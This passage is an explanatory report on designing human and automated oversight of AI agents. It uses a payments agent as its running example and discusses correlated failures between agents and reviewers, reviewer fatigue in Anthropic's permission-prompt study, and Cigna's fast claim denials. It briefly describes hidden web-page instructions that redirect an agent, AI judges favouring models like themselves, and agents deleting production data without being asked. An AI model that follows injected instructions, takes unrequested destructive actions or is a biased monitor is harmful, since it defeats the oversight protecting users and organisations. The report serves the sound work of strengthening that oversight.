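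A cumulative limit addresses part of the problem. Suppose the payments agent may transfer up to €1,000 at a time without approval. It could make 40 payments of €900, a total of €36,000, without review. If the owner also sets a daily limit of €5,000, the sixth payment must wait, and the unreviewed loss that day is at most €4,500. The owner should therefore rate the consequence of such payments by the total that the limits allow, not by the size of one payment.

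Terminal 3, a data privacy company described in IMDA's framework, limits its payroll agent in this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may access, limits expense claims, and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a buffer. Secure hardware outside the agent blocks anything beyond those terms. The cap doesn't ensure that the money reaches the right people, so the process also has to check account details.

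Cumulative limits work for things that software can count, such as money, deleted files or blocked addresses. They are less useful when the harm comes from a combination of actions. An agent might read a customer list, compress it and upload the file to an outside website. Each step may be permitted, and the agent performs each only once. A reviewer who sees the whole plan could notice that customer data is about to leave the company. Software can also enforce a rule about the combination, such as requiring approval for any upload after the agent has read customer data.

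Reviewing the plan is not enough if the agent's instructions change later. For example, a web page that the agent reads during the task may contain hidden instructions to send the file elsewhere. The approved plan would not include that step, so protection depends on software that stops the agent when it departs from the plan.

When one agent delegates to others, limits also have to apply to the agents as a group. Five agents with separate daily limits of €5,000 could together spend €25,000 a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* assigns responsibility for coherent oversight to whoever operates the layer that coordinates the agents. For payments, that operator would need to set one limit on the five agents' combined spending.

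## What makes a reviewer independent of the system under review?

Holding a payment for approval helps only if the reviewer notices the agent's errors. She may miss them because the same invoices confuse them both, because her manager rewards quick approvals, or because she reads the agent's recommendation before she opens the invoice. Moving her to another department would change who rewards her, but the same invoices would still confuse her.

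### How shared difficulty weakens a second check

Suppose the payments agent makes an error on 4.8 per cent of invoices, and a reviewer would miss an error, if there were one, on 16 per cent of invoices. If the two fail independently, errors get through on 0.77 per cent of invoices (4.8 per cent × 16 per cent). The true rate can be much higher if the same invoices are hard for both.

Ghanem describes this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software. For an item x, let b(x) be the probability that the generating system makes an error, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses an error if there is one. For any one item, the model assumes that these two failures are independent. The chance that an error occurs and escapes is then b(x) times t(x), and averaging over all the items gives the escape probability:

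P(escape) = E[b·t] = E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over the items the system actually handles. The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive when the reviewer tends to be more likely to miss an error on items where the system errs more often. Multiplying the two average rates leaves this term out.

In the payments example, the averages could conceal 9,000 easy invoices and 1,000 hard ones:

| | Easy | Hard | All |
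|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent's error rate | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Errors | 180 | 300 | 480 |
| Reviewer's miss rate | 10% | 70% | 16% (average over invoices) |
| Errors that escape | 18 | 210 | 228 |

The reviewer misses 228 errors, about three times the 77 expected if the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the system's. Of the missed errors, 210 are in the hard tenth of the invoices.

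The coincident-failure ratio measures this gap by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by her miss rate on errors seeded independently of the system. A ratio of 1 means independence. Here she misses 228 of the agent's 480 errors, or 47.5 per cent, against 16 per cent of seeded errors spread evenly over the invoices, which gives a ratio of about 3. The placement of the seeded errors matters a great deal, because if the company puts them only in easy invoices, the reviewer will seem to catch 90 per cent of errors when she catches barely half of the agent's.

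The ratio can also fall below 1. A second reviewer with the same average miss rate of 16 per cent might miss 10 per cent of errors in hard invoices and 16.7 per cent in easy ones. She would miss 60 errors, fewer than independence predicts, because she does best on the invoices where the agent does worst. Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately using different methods can, in principle, bring the ratio below 1.

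A low ratio doesn't make someone a good reviewer. A reviewer who misses 40 per cent of both the agent's errors and seeded ones has a perfect ratio of 1. Another who misses 3 per cent of the agent's errors and 1 per cent of seeded ones has a ratio of 3 and is far more useful. The ratio helps explain why errors escape, but a company choosing between reviewers should compare how many of the agent's errors each catches.

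### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The classic test of independence comes from software engineering. In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program to make the same simplified missile-launch decision, without communicating with each other. The experimenters then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

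Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

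Most of these failures came from a few shared mistakes. In the most common one, programs that should have checked the smallest circle containing three points instead used the circle passing through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in the output of several agents. Among the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

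Redundancy still reduced failures on average. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote on each input within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very poor program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

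That experiment used only one specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. The models were prompted directly, without an agent. On ordinary test cases, 66 per cent of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance. The figure rose to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size.

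In the same study, voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was 24 per cent. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on which tests a program failed, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A company that runs a second copy of its agent's model with the instruction "be a sceptical reviewer" should therefore not assume that it has an independent check.

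Both studies assume that, under independence, a program is equally likely to fail on any input. But some inputs are harder than others, so part of the excess in joint failures comes from hard inputs and not from a flaw that the models share. The cause makes little difference at a gate, where the error escapes either way, but it does affect the remedy, because replacing the model won't help if an invoice is illegible.

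### AI systems that judge other AI systems

Two programs that do the same job are an imperfect stand-in for a system and its reviewer. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether AI systems that build, defend and attack software fail together when they share a model. Studies of language models that judge other models are closer to the case of a reviewer checking a system.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different architectures.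 Models used as judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so a measure of shared mistakes has to allow for that. If two independent models are each 90 per cent accurate, they will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will agree on 82 per cent by chance. A standard measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the models are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, the result is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to take the models' confidence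 into account. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others, without giving the judges the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge rated a small model from its own family 71 per cent correct and a larger model from another family 67 per cent. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small model scored 41 per cent and the larger one 51 per cent. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from a payment run, so the exact figures may not carry over.

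Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, also found shared errors. The errors of ten AI judges had an average correlation of 0.21. By the usual formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges (10/(1 + 9 × 0.21)). The dependence was stronger among the accurate frontier models they tested, including models from different providers. If ten AI checkers all approve a company's payment, the company therefore has much weaker evidence than ten independent approvals would provide.

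A different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that their errors were correlated too. The paper could not separate the possible causes. One is that human raters disagreed about some of the answers, in which case some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable answers that differ from the raters' labels.

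Ghanem lists six things that a system and its checker may share. Applied to the payments agent and an AI checker, they suggest different remedies:

| What they may share | How it could affect a payment | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both learned the same idea of a normal invoice | Compare the invoice with the company's own records |
| Underlying model | Both misread the same unusual layout | Use another model family and measure the ratio |
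| Vendor and training procedure | The checker favours answers that resemble its own | Hide which system wrote the answer |
| Tools and context | One false entry in the supplier database misleads both | Use a second source for bank details |
| Method of checking | Both rely on learned patterns | Have ordinary software compare the account numbers |
| Standard of correctness | Both apply a payment policy that is wrong | Ask the policy's owner to review it |

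A checker bought from another vendor is trained by a different procedure and may use a different underlying model, but the training data probably still overlap. Ordinary software that compares two account numbers doesn't share the models' learned tendencies, but it catches only mismatches and would not detect that the company never received the goods.

None of these experiments used a person as the checker. People may well make different mistakes from a language model, but the 1986 experiment shows that people with similar training also fail on the same cases. A company can only find out whether its reviewers' mistakes differ from its system's by comparing the two.

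A checker may have different blind spots from the agent and still add little protection if it is not competent. Ghanem cites a study in which the language model GPT-4 judged whether code was secure. Trivial renaming changed its answer in about one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions changed it in about one in four.

### Who should pay, appraise and appoint reviewers?

A reviewer who spots an error must also be willing to refuse the payment. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, therefore distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. According to Ghanem, verification counts as independent under the standard only if the organisation performing it has all three.

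The payments agent's reviewers have technical independence if they did not build or configure the agent and they work out for themselves what a correct payment looks like. They have managerial independence if someone outside the payments team decides what they examine and how closely. They have financial independence if the payments team can't cut their budget for refusing too many transfers.

Ghanem objects that two organisations can meet the whole standard and still license the same AI model, and so share its blind spots. This is a good reason to measure the coincident-failure ratio as well. The organisational rules are still useful because they address pressure on the reviewer, which changing the model would not remove.

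US bank regulators use a similar idea called "effective challenge". In guidance from 2011, the Federal Reserve said that it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence". The Federal Reserve replaced that guidance with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on 17 April. Effective challenge now requires experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. The definition no longer mentions incentives, but the guidance still describes misaligned incentives between developers and validators as a conflict of interest.

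The guidance also states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on the bank's organisational structure. A separate reporting line therefore does not prove that a review is rigorous. A bank could reply that structure affects rigour, since a rigorous review is harder to carry out when the people under review set the reviewer's bonus.

The Federal Reserve's text is not binding, and failing to follow it does not in itself lead to supervisory criticism. It excludes generative and agentic AI, although it expects banks to set suitable controls for tools outside its scope. The OCC (2026), another of the three regulators, said the agencies planned to request information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI. Effective challenge also concerns people who examine a whole model, whereas a reviewer at a gate decides on single items, but the principle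 still applies by analogy.

A control function such as risk or internal finance should appoint and appraise the payment reviewers, and pay them from a budget that the payments team doesn't control. The accountable owner should not have sole power to remove a reviewer, particularly if the owner's own bonus depends on the volume of payments. A fixed salary is safer than a fee per case, which rewards speed, or a bonus for each refusal, which rewards blocking valid payments. Appraisals should use cases where the right answer is known, and count both the errors a reviewer lets through and the valid payments she refuses.

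If the agent's vendor also supplies the reviewers, the company should ask who bears the cost when a reviewer refuses a payment. A vendor that advertises a low refusal rate has a reason to want its reviewers to approve payments.

These arrangements are expensive for a firm with ten employees. Such a firm could have someone from another team approve transfers to new bank accounts and ask its outside accountant to check a sample of the rest. This is weaker than a separate control function, but it means the person who wants the payment made is not the only one who sees it.

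### Judging the case before seeing the answer

A reviewer can lose her independence by reading the agent's answer first, even if she has the right expertise and a supportive manager. In the escape formula, the reviewer's chance of missing an error depends only on the item. Ghanem points out that this no longer holds when the reviewer reads the agent's answer before forming a view. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits what is known about automation bias.

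Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a remedy in 2021 with 199 online participants, who made decisions about nutrition with the help of a simulated AI. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw its recommendation. Others had to wait for it or request it. These designs reduced the tendency to accept wrong advice, compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The main result combines the different designs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of deciding first. Online participants also have less at stake than an accountant who approves real payments.

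Reviewers who dislike a procedure will look for ways around it. A tired reviewer who is told to record an initial view may enter "approve" every time and then read the agent's answer. The form should therefore ask for something she can get only from the evidence. For example, she could use the invoice and the purchase order to enter the amount due and the last four digits of the supplier's account number. Software would then compare her entries with the transfer the agent has prepared and show her any difference.

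Judging payments from scratch can take much longer than confirming the agent's answers. If the first takes three minutes per payment and the second takes one, 200 payments take ten hours instead of three hours and twenty minutes. It makes sense to require a first judgement for transfers that are large or go to new accounts, and to handle routine payments another way.

People can also become attached to their first answer and reject a valid correction. So after the reviewer records her own answer, she should see the agent's and be free to change hers. The gate should keep both her first and final answers. If she often switches from a correct answer to the agent's wrong one, the company has direct evidence of automation bias, which a log of final approvals would not show.

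### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

Judging first protects the reviewer only if the evidence on her screen is also independent of the agent. Suppose the agent misreads one digit of an account number. Its summary will repeat the wrong digit and may also state that the details match. A reviewer who compares the summary with the proposed transfer will find no discrepancy, because both contain the same mistake.

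A request to approve a transfer should show the transfer exactly as the bank will receive it, next to the original invoice and the supplier's stored bank details. Software outside the agent should retrieve these documents and log the agent's actions, and the agent should not be able to edit the documents or the log. Automated filters have the same weakness as human reviewers, and some designs also hide the agent's reasoning from them.

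Even source records can share a fault. If a fraudster sends an invoice with a new account number and the agent updates the supplier database to match, the two records agree but both are wrong. The reviewer then needs a source that neither the fraudster nor the agent could have changed. For example, she could call the supplier on a phone number from an old contract, but not on the number on the new invoice.

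### Do explanations help reviewers find errors?

An agent's explanation can be just as fluent when its answer is wrong as when it is right, and reading it takes time the reviewer could spend checking the invoice. In Buçinca's experiment, people relied more on wrong advice when the design showed an explanation alongside the recommendation than when it made them think first.

The type of explanation an AI gives can affect how much people rely on its wrong answers. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze unaided. They helped little when the maze was already easy. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. However, a maze has one correct exit path that anyone can trace,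 so the result applies best to tasks where the reviewer can immediately see whether the explanation is right.

The agent should point the reviewer to the evidence, and she should read it herself. For a payment, the agent could highlight the line of the invoice that contains the account number, so that she can compare it with the stored details in seconds. "This supplier has been verified and the amount is consistent with previous orders" is much less useful, because she would have to repeat the agent's work to check it.

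### Does independence deprive reviewers of knowledge they need?

A reviewer who knows nothing about the agent will look for errors in the wrong places, but the organisational rules bar its developers, who know it best, from reviewing it. Experts who have tried overseeing an AI system also ask for more contact with it. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

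Many participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as working out where the AI was strong or weak, or concentrating on borderline grades. They wanted to understand how the system reached its decisions and to discuss cases with colleagues and with the AI. The workshops recorded what people wanted and how the work felt, but did not test whether these features would help anyone catch more errors.

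Much of the conflict disappears if a company separates knowledge about the system from the system's answer in a particular case. A payment reviewer who knows that the agent often misreads credit notes can check them more carefully. In the escape formula, this lowers her miss rate where the agent's error rate is highest. In the earlier example, halving her miss rate on the hard tenth of invoices would prevent 105 of the 228 escapes, while halving it on the easy nine-tenths would prevent only 9. This knowledge makes her a more independent check in the statistical sense, even though it comes from the developers.

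The reviewer should, however, see the agent's verdict on a credit note only after she has recorded her own. The same order works for discussion with colleagues. Two reviewers who each decide alone and then compare their answers can learn from a disagreement. If they talk first, the company may not get two independent opinions.

Developers can brief reviewers, publish a list of known faults and answer technical questions, but they should not decide individual cases or appraise the reviewers' performance. Reviewers still rely partly on developers to learn about the agent's weaknesses, and developers can't warn them about weaknesses they haven't found. Reviewers should therefore keep their own record of the agent's errors and occasionally examine cases that nobody has marked as difficult.

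## What does a heavy load do to reviewers?

A reviewer with independent evidence and a supportive manager can still miss errors if she has too many requests to judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of this. In manual mode, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asks the user for permission before it acts. The post explains why an automated check will now decide most of those requests.

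Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

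Only 143 testers refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate did not change with session length.

### What people added to the automated check

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

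| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gate that required both the testers and the check to agree would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That catch rate is little more than half a percentage point higher than the check's alone, but 76 points higher than the testers' alone.

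The testers also did worse on the commands that the check missed. If their misses had been independent of the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6 per cent) of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused 6. Ghanem's covariance formula for a system and its reviewer also works for two checkers, and here it gives 110 joint misses against 100 expected, a ratio of 1.1. If each tester's result were independent of the others', a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred studies. The evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands, and Anthropic doesn't report how many different ones it used.

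The study measured what people do while they click through prompts in the middle of other work, so its result of six added catches in a thousand does not show the most people could add. A programmer who received only the 116 commands that the check allowed, with time to read each one, might refuse far more of them.

### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let the tool run longer without interruption. The testers may have been careless because they worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not damage anything of their own. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than a programmer at home. Nobody can tell from the study which influence was stronger.

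Each tester saw only one planted command, so the catch rate of 13.6 per cent could mean that everyone reads about one prompt in seven, or that one tester in seven reads every prompt and the others read none. Planting several commands per person would distinguish the two. In the first case, a company needs to change the work, but in the second it could also improve the catch rate a lot by choosing different reviewers.

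Part of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also be due to a change in which testers were counted, not a change in their attention. Testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached 50 prompts may have contained more careless people from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers reached that point, but the overall average gives a rough upper limit. If the refusal rate fell steadily from 17 to 5 per cent, the late group had at most about 300 testers, and the 5 per cent figure represents 15 refusals or fewer.

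The post reports what share of the dangerous commands the testers and the check each caught in the experiment, but not what share of the harmless ones they refused, so it doesn't show how much valid work each would have blocked. The study is therefore stronger evidence that hurried people miss dangerous commands than that the check is the better judge overall.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in data from real use. An AI model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both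 figures also cover only flagged sessions, and harm is presumably much rarer in ordinary ones.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't support that interpretation, but the planted commands do.

Suppose one command in 1,000 deserves refusal. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.9 per cent of commands, more than the 97 per cent that Claude Code's users approve. Someone who refused 3 per cent at random, without reading any, would match the users' rate and catch 3 per cent of the dangerous commands. You can't tell careful reviewers from careless ones by their approval rates unless you know how many requests were bad. The right answer to a planted command is known, so the 13.6 per cent figure from planted commands is much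 more informative than the 97 per cent approval rate.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to the agent. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because people have more reasons to reject a plan. A programmer may prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, while few people have preferences about a command that lists the files in a folder. Plans are also rarer and give more context. Both differences could help reviewers, but the 39 per cent figure doesn't separate their effects.

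Settings files give a clearer sign of strain. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Five per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed the agent to start a programming language such as Python, which is almost the same permission, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

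These users deliberately removed the gate because they had decided that the protection wasn't worth the interruptions. A company that counts only the errors its reviewers miss will overlook this effect, because requests that never reach a reviewer aren't included in the reviewer's catch rate.

### Long sessions and falling attention

The oldest human-factors explanation for missed errors is the decline of vigilance, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour applies to watching a source where almost nothing happens. Permission prompts are different because each one requires a response. But pressing "approve" can become a habit, and the reviewer then keeps responding without examining anything, like Bainbridge's operators who wrote down readings without noticing them.

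Mitchell and colleagues connect this with the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Routine decisions encourage fast thinking, but a dangerous command needs slow thinking, and people don't switch easily in the middle of a task. A programmer who has approved 50 harmless commands has no reason to slow down until she notices that the next one is different, and noticing that takes some of the attention she has stopped giving.

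To judge a command properly, the reviewer must also remember the agent's goal, what it has already done and where the current step fits in its plan. A command to empty a folder may be harmless at the start of a task but disastrous an hour later, when the folder contains the only copy of the results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces don't help reviewers hold all this in working memory. As the session goes on, the reviewer has more to remember and is probably more tired.

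If the catch rate fell because reviewers were tired, a break should restore it. Anthropic's study didn't compare catch rates before and after a break, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to tiredness.

### Rare errors

Even a fully rested reviewer may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, partly because it is rational for her to demand more evidence before refusing approval.

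Let p be the share of requests that are faulty, M the cost of letting a faulty one through, and F the cost of refusing a sound one. Let L be the strength of the evidence, meaning how many times more likely it would be if the request were faulty than if it were sound. A reviewer who wants to minimise the expected cost should refuse when

L > (F/M) × (1 − p)/p

Suppose a missed error costs 100 times as much as a needless refusal. The threshold then depends on how common errors are:

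| Share of faulty requests | Evidence needed to refuse (L) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 |

If one payment in ten is faulty, the reviewer should refuse a payment unless the evidence clearly favours it. If one in 10,000 is faulty, she should approve a payment with a slightly odd account name, even though the same oddity would have justified a refusal in the first queue. With the same eyesight, knowledge and motivation, she misses a larger share of the errors in the second queue because many of them look only slightly odd.

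This can't be the whole explanation for Anthropic's result. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the evidence against them should have passed any sensible threshold. Most testers who approved one probably hadn't read it properly, although some may have failed to recognise the danger or may not have cared what happened in a test environment.

The rarity of dangerous commands can also discourage reviewers from reading carefully. If careful reading takes ten seconds per prompt and one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command she finds. Skipping the reading saves time at every prompt and almost never causes harm she can see.

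In an ordinary session, this effect grows together with tiredness. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has worked longer than one who has seen five, and she also has better grounds to expect the next one to be harmless. Either could make her refuse less often. To separate the two, an experimenter could give two groups sessions of the same length, with one dangerous command in each of the first group's sessions and ten in each of the second's. If the second group catches a larger share of the dangerous commands at the same point in the session, rarity has an effect that tiredness doesn't explain.

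### Trust in a reliable system

Complacency is closely related, but it depends on trust in a particular source. People check a machine less when it has worked well, especially if they have something else to do. A reviewer might closely examine a command from an unfamiliar agent but approve the same command with little scrutiny when it comes from an agent that has been right for months.

Competing work takes attention away from review. Claude Code's users have the double role that Mitchell and colleagues warn about, because they are usually trying to finish a piece of software and each permission prompt interrupts them. A reviewer whose only job is to approve payments doesn't have that conflict, but she may want to clear her queue.

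Complacency can cancel part of the benefit of a better agent. For example, if the payments agent makes errors on 2 per cent of invoices and the reviewer catches 80 per cent of them, 0.4 per cent of invoices go out wrong. Suppose the vendor then cuts the agent's error rate to 0.5 per cent, but the reviewer comes to trust the agent and catches only 40 per cent of its errors. Now 0.3 per cent of invoices go out wrong, so escaped errors have fallen by only 25 per cent even though the agent makes 75 per cent fewer errors.

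The company is still better off in this example, but it may have assumed a catch rate of 80 per cent and expected errors to escape on only 0.1 per cent of invoices. It might then raise the payment limit or cut the number of reviewers because of a figure that was no longer true once the agent improved. A catch rate measured with one version of a system may not apply to the next.

### When there is no time to review

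Tiredness and trust make a reviewer less likely to notice an error she could have found, while time pressure can make some errors impossible to find. Suppose a proper payment review takes 10 seconds to read the amount, 60 to compare the account number with the stored details and 120 to confirm that the goods arrived. A reviewer with 190 seconds can complete all three steps. With 75 seconds, she has to skip the last step, and she will miss every payment for goods that never arrived, however alert she is. With 15 seconds, she will also miss every wrong account number unless the amount makes her suspicious.

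The American health insurer Cigna became the best-known example of very fast review after ProPublica published an investigation with The Capitol Forum in March 2023. Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check claims for common tests and treatments. The system checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one that Cigna accepted as a reason for the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor for denial.

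According to internal records that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off 50 denials took about ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. Even if she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

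The system's design made the reviews fast. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the denials in batches. The doctor who led the system's development said that reviewing each rejection by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. A simple calculation supports his point about staffing. At five minutes per claim, 300,000 denials would take 25,000 hours, which is nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. Many of the tests cost only a few hundred dollars, and former executives said that processing a single denial in the ordinary way could cost as much.

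The doctors' attention therefore hardly mattered, because a doctor who doesn't open the file can't discover that a patient had a good reason for a test, even if she spends a minute on the denial instead of a second. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she lacks epistemic access.

One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. A single case can't show how often PxDx was wrong, and appeals were unlikely to show it either, because Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 per cent of people would appeal. Most mistaken denials would therefore never have come back to the doctors who signed them.

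### Cigna's reply and the court case

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx had sped up payments to physicians and that the media had misrepresented it.

In a longer fact sheet, Cigna describes PxDx as simple software that matches codes and involves no AI. Cigna says it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost procedures, paid 94 per cent of the claims automatically and had medical directors review the mismatches. Patients had already received the treatment, and their doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code or appeal. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. ProPublica reported that the directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled. The scorecard doesn't reward them directly, but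 it shows them that the company tracks their volume.

The high payment rate is relevant to whether PxDx served patients well overall, but not to the quality of the gate, because payments were automatic and doctors signed only the denials. Whether PxDx counts as AI also matters little here, because a doctor who signs 50 results at once without seeing the evidence is as weak a check on a neural network as on a list of codes.

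Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the promise is not kept if an algorithm makes the decision and the doctor only "pushes the button".

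The court ruled on the wording of particular insurance plans. At that stage it had to accept the patients' factual allegations as true, so it did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim. It also dismissed some of the legal claims. Three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because they did not oppose Cigna's evidence that their insurance claims had never gone through it. According to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the other three kept a claim that Cigna had breached its duties as administrator of their plans, and two of them also kept a claim under California's unfair competition law.

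Cigna disputes the 1.2-second average, which comes from reported internal documents. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied the paragraph containing the figure and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the California plaintiffs asked the court on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million members.

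### Telling the causes apart

A company that finds its reviewers missing errors has to know why before it spends money on a remedy. Long sessions, rare errors, trust and time pressure can all produce the same low catch rate, but they respond differently when the company changes one thing and leaves the rest alone:

| Likely cause | Change one thing | Result that supports this cause |
|---|---|---|
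| Volume | Test the same reviewer before and after a break | She catches more after the break |
| Rarity | Plant more errors in sessions of the same length | She catches a larger share |
| Trust in the system | Hide which system produced the item | She checks more closely |
| Time pressure | Allow more time for the same items | She finds errors that need the steps she had skipped |

High volume best explains why a reviewer's performance declines during a session, and it also gives people a reason to switch the gate off. The remedy is fewer requests or shorter review periods. Rare errors and trust in the system can make a reviewer less careful even if she sees only 20 cases a day, so a smaller queue may not help her much. She needs to see errors, or to follow a procedure that makes her examine the evidence whatever she expects to find. Time pressure has a more regular effect, because the reviewer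 misses the kinds of error that take longest to check. The company then has to provide more time or give that step to someone else.

The causes often occur together. A programmer near the end of a long session with a reliable agent is tired, expects no danger and wants to finish her own work. Anthropic's study shows how badly people can perform under such conditions, but because it didn't vary them separately, it doesn't show which one hurt performance most. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is consistent with the study only if those reviews are few and slow enough to avoid the conditions in which 910 of 1,053 testers approved a dangerous command.

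## How can the load be kept within what reviewers can handle?

Before a gate goes into use, a company can estimate how many reviewers it needs. Suppose the gate will hold 500 of the payments agent's transfers a day, and a proper review takes six minutes on average. Each reviewer works an eight-hour shift but reviews for only six hours, because breaks, training and discussion of difficult cases take up the rest. With no idle time, she could finish 60 reviews per shift.

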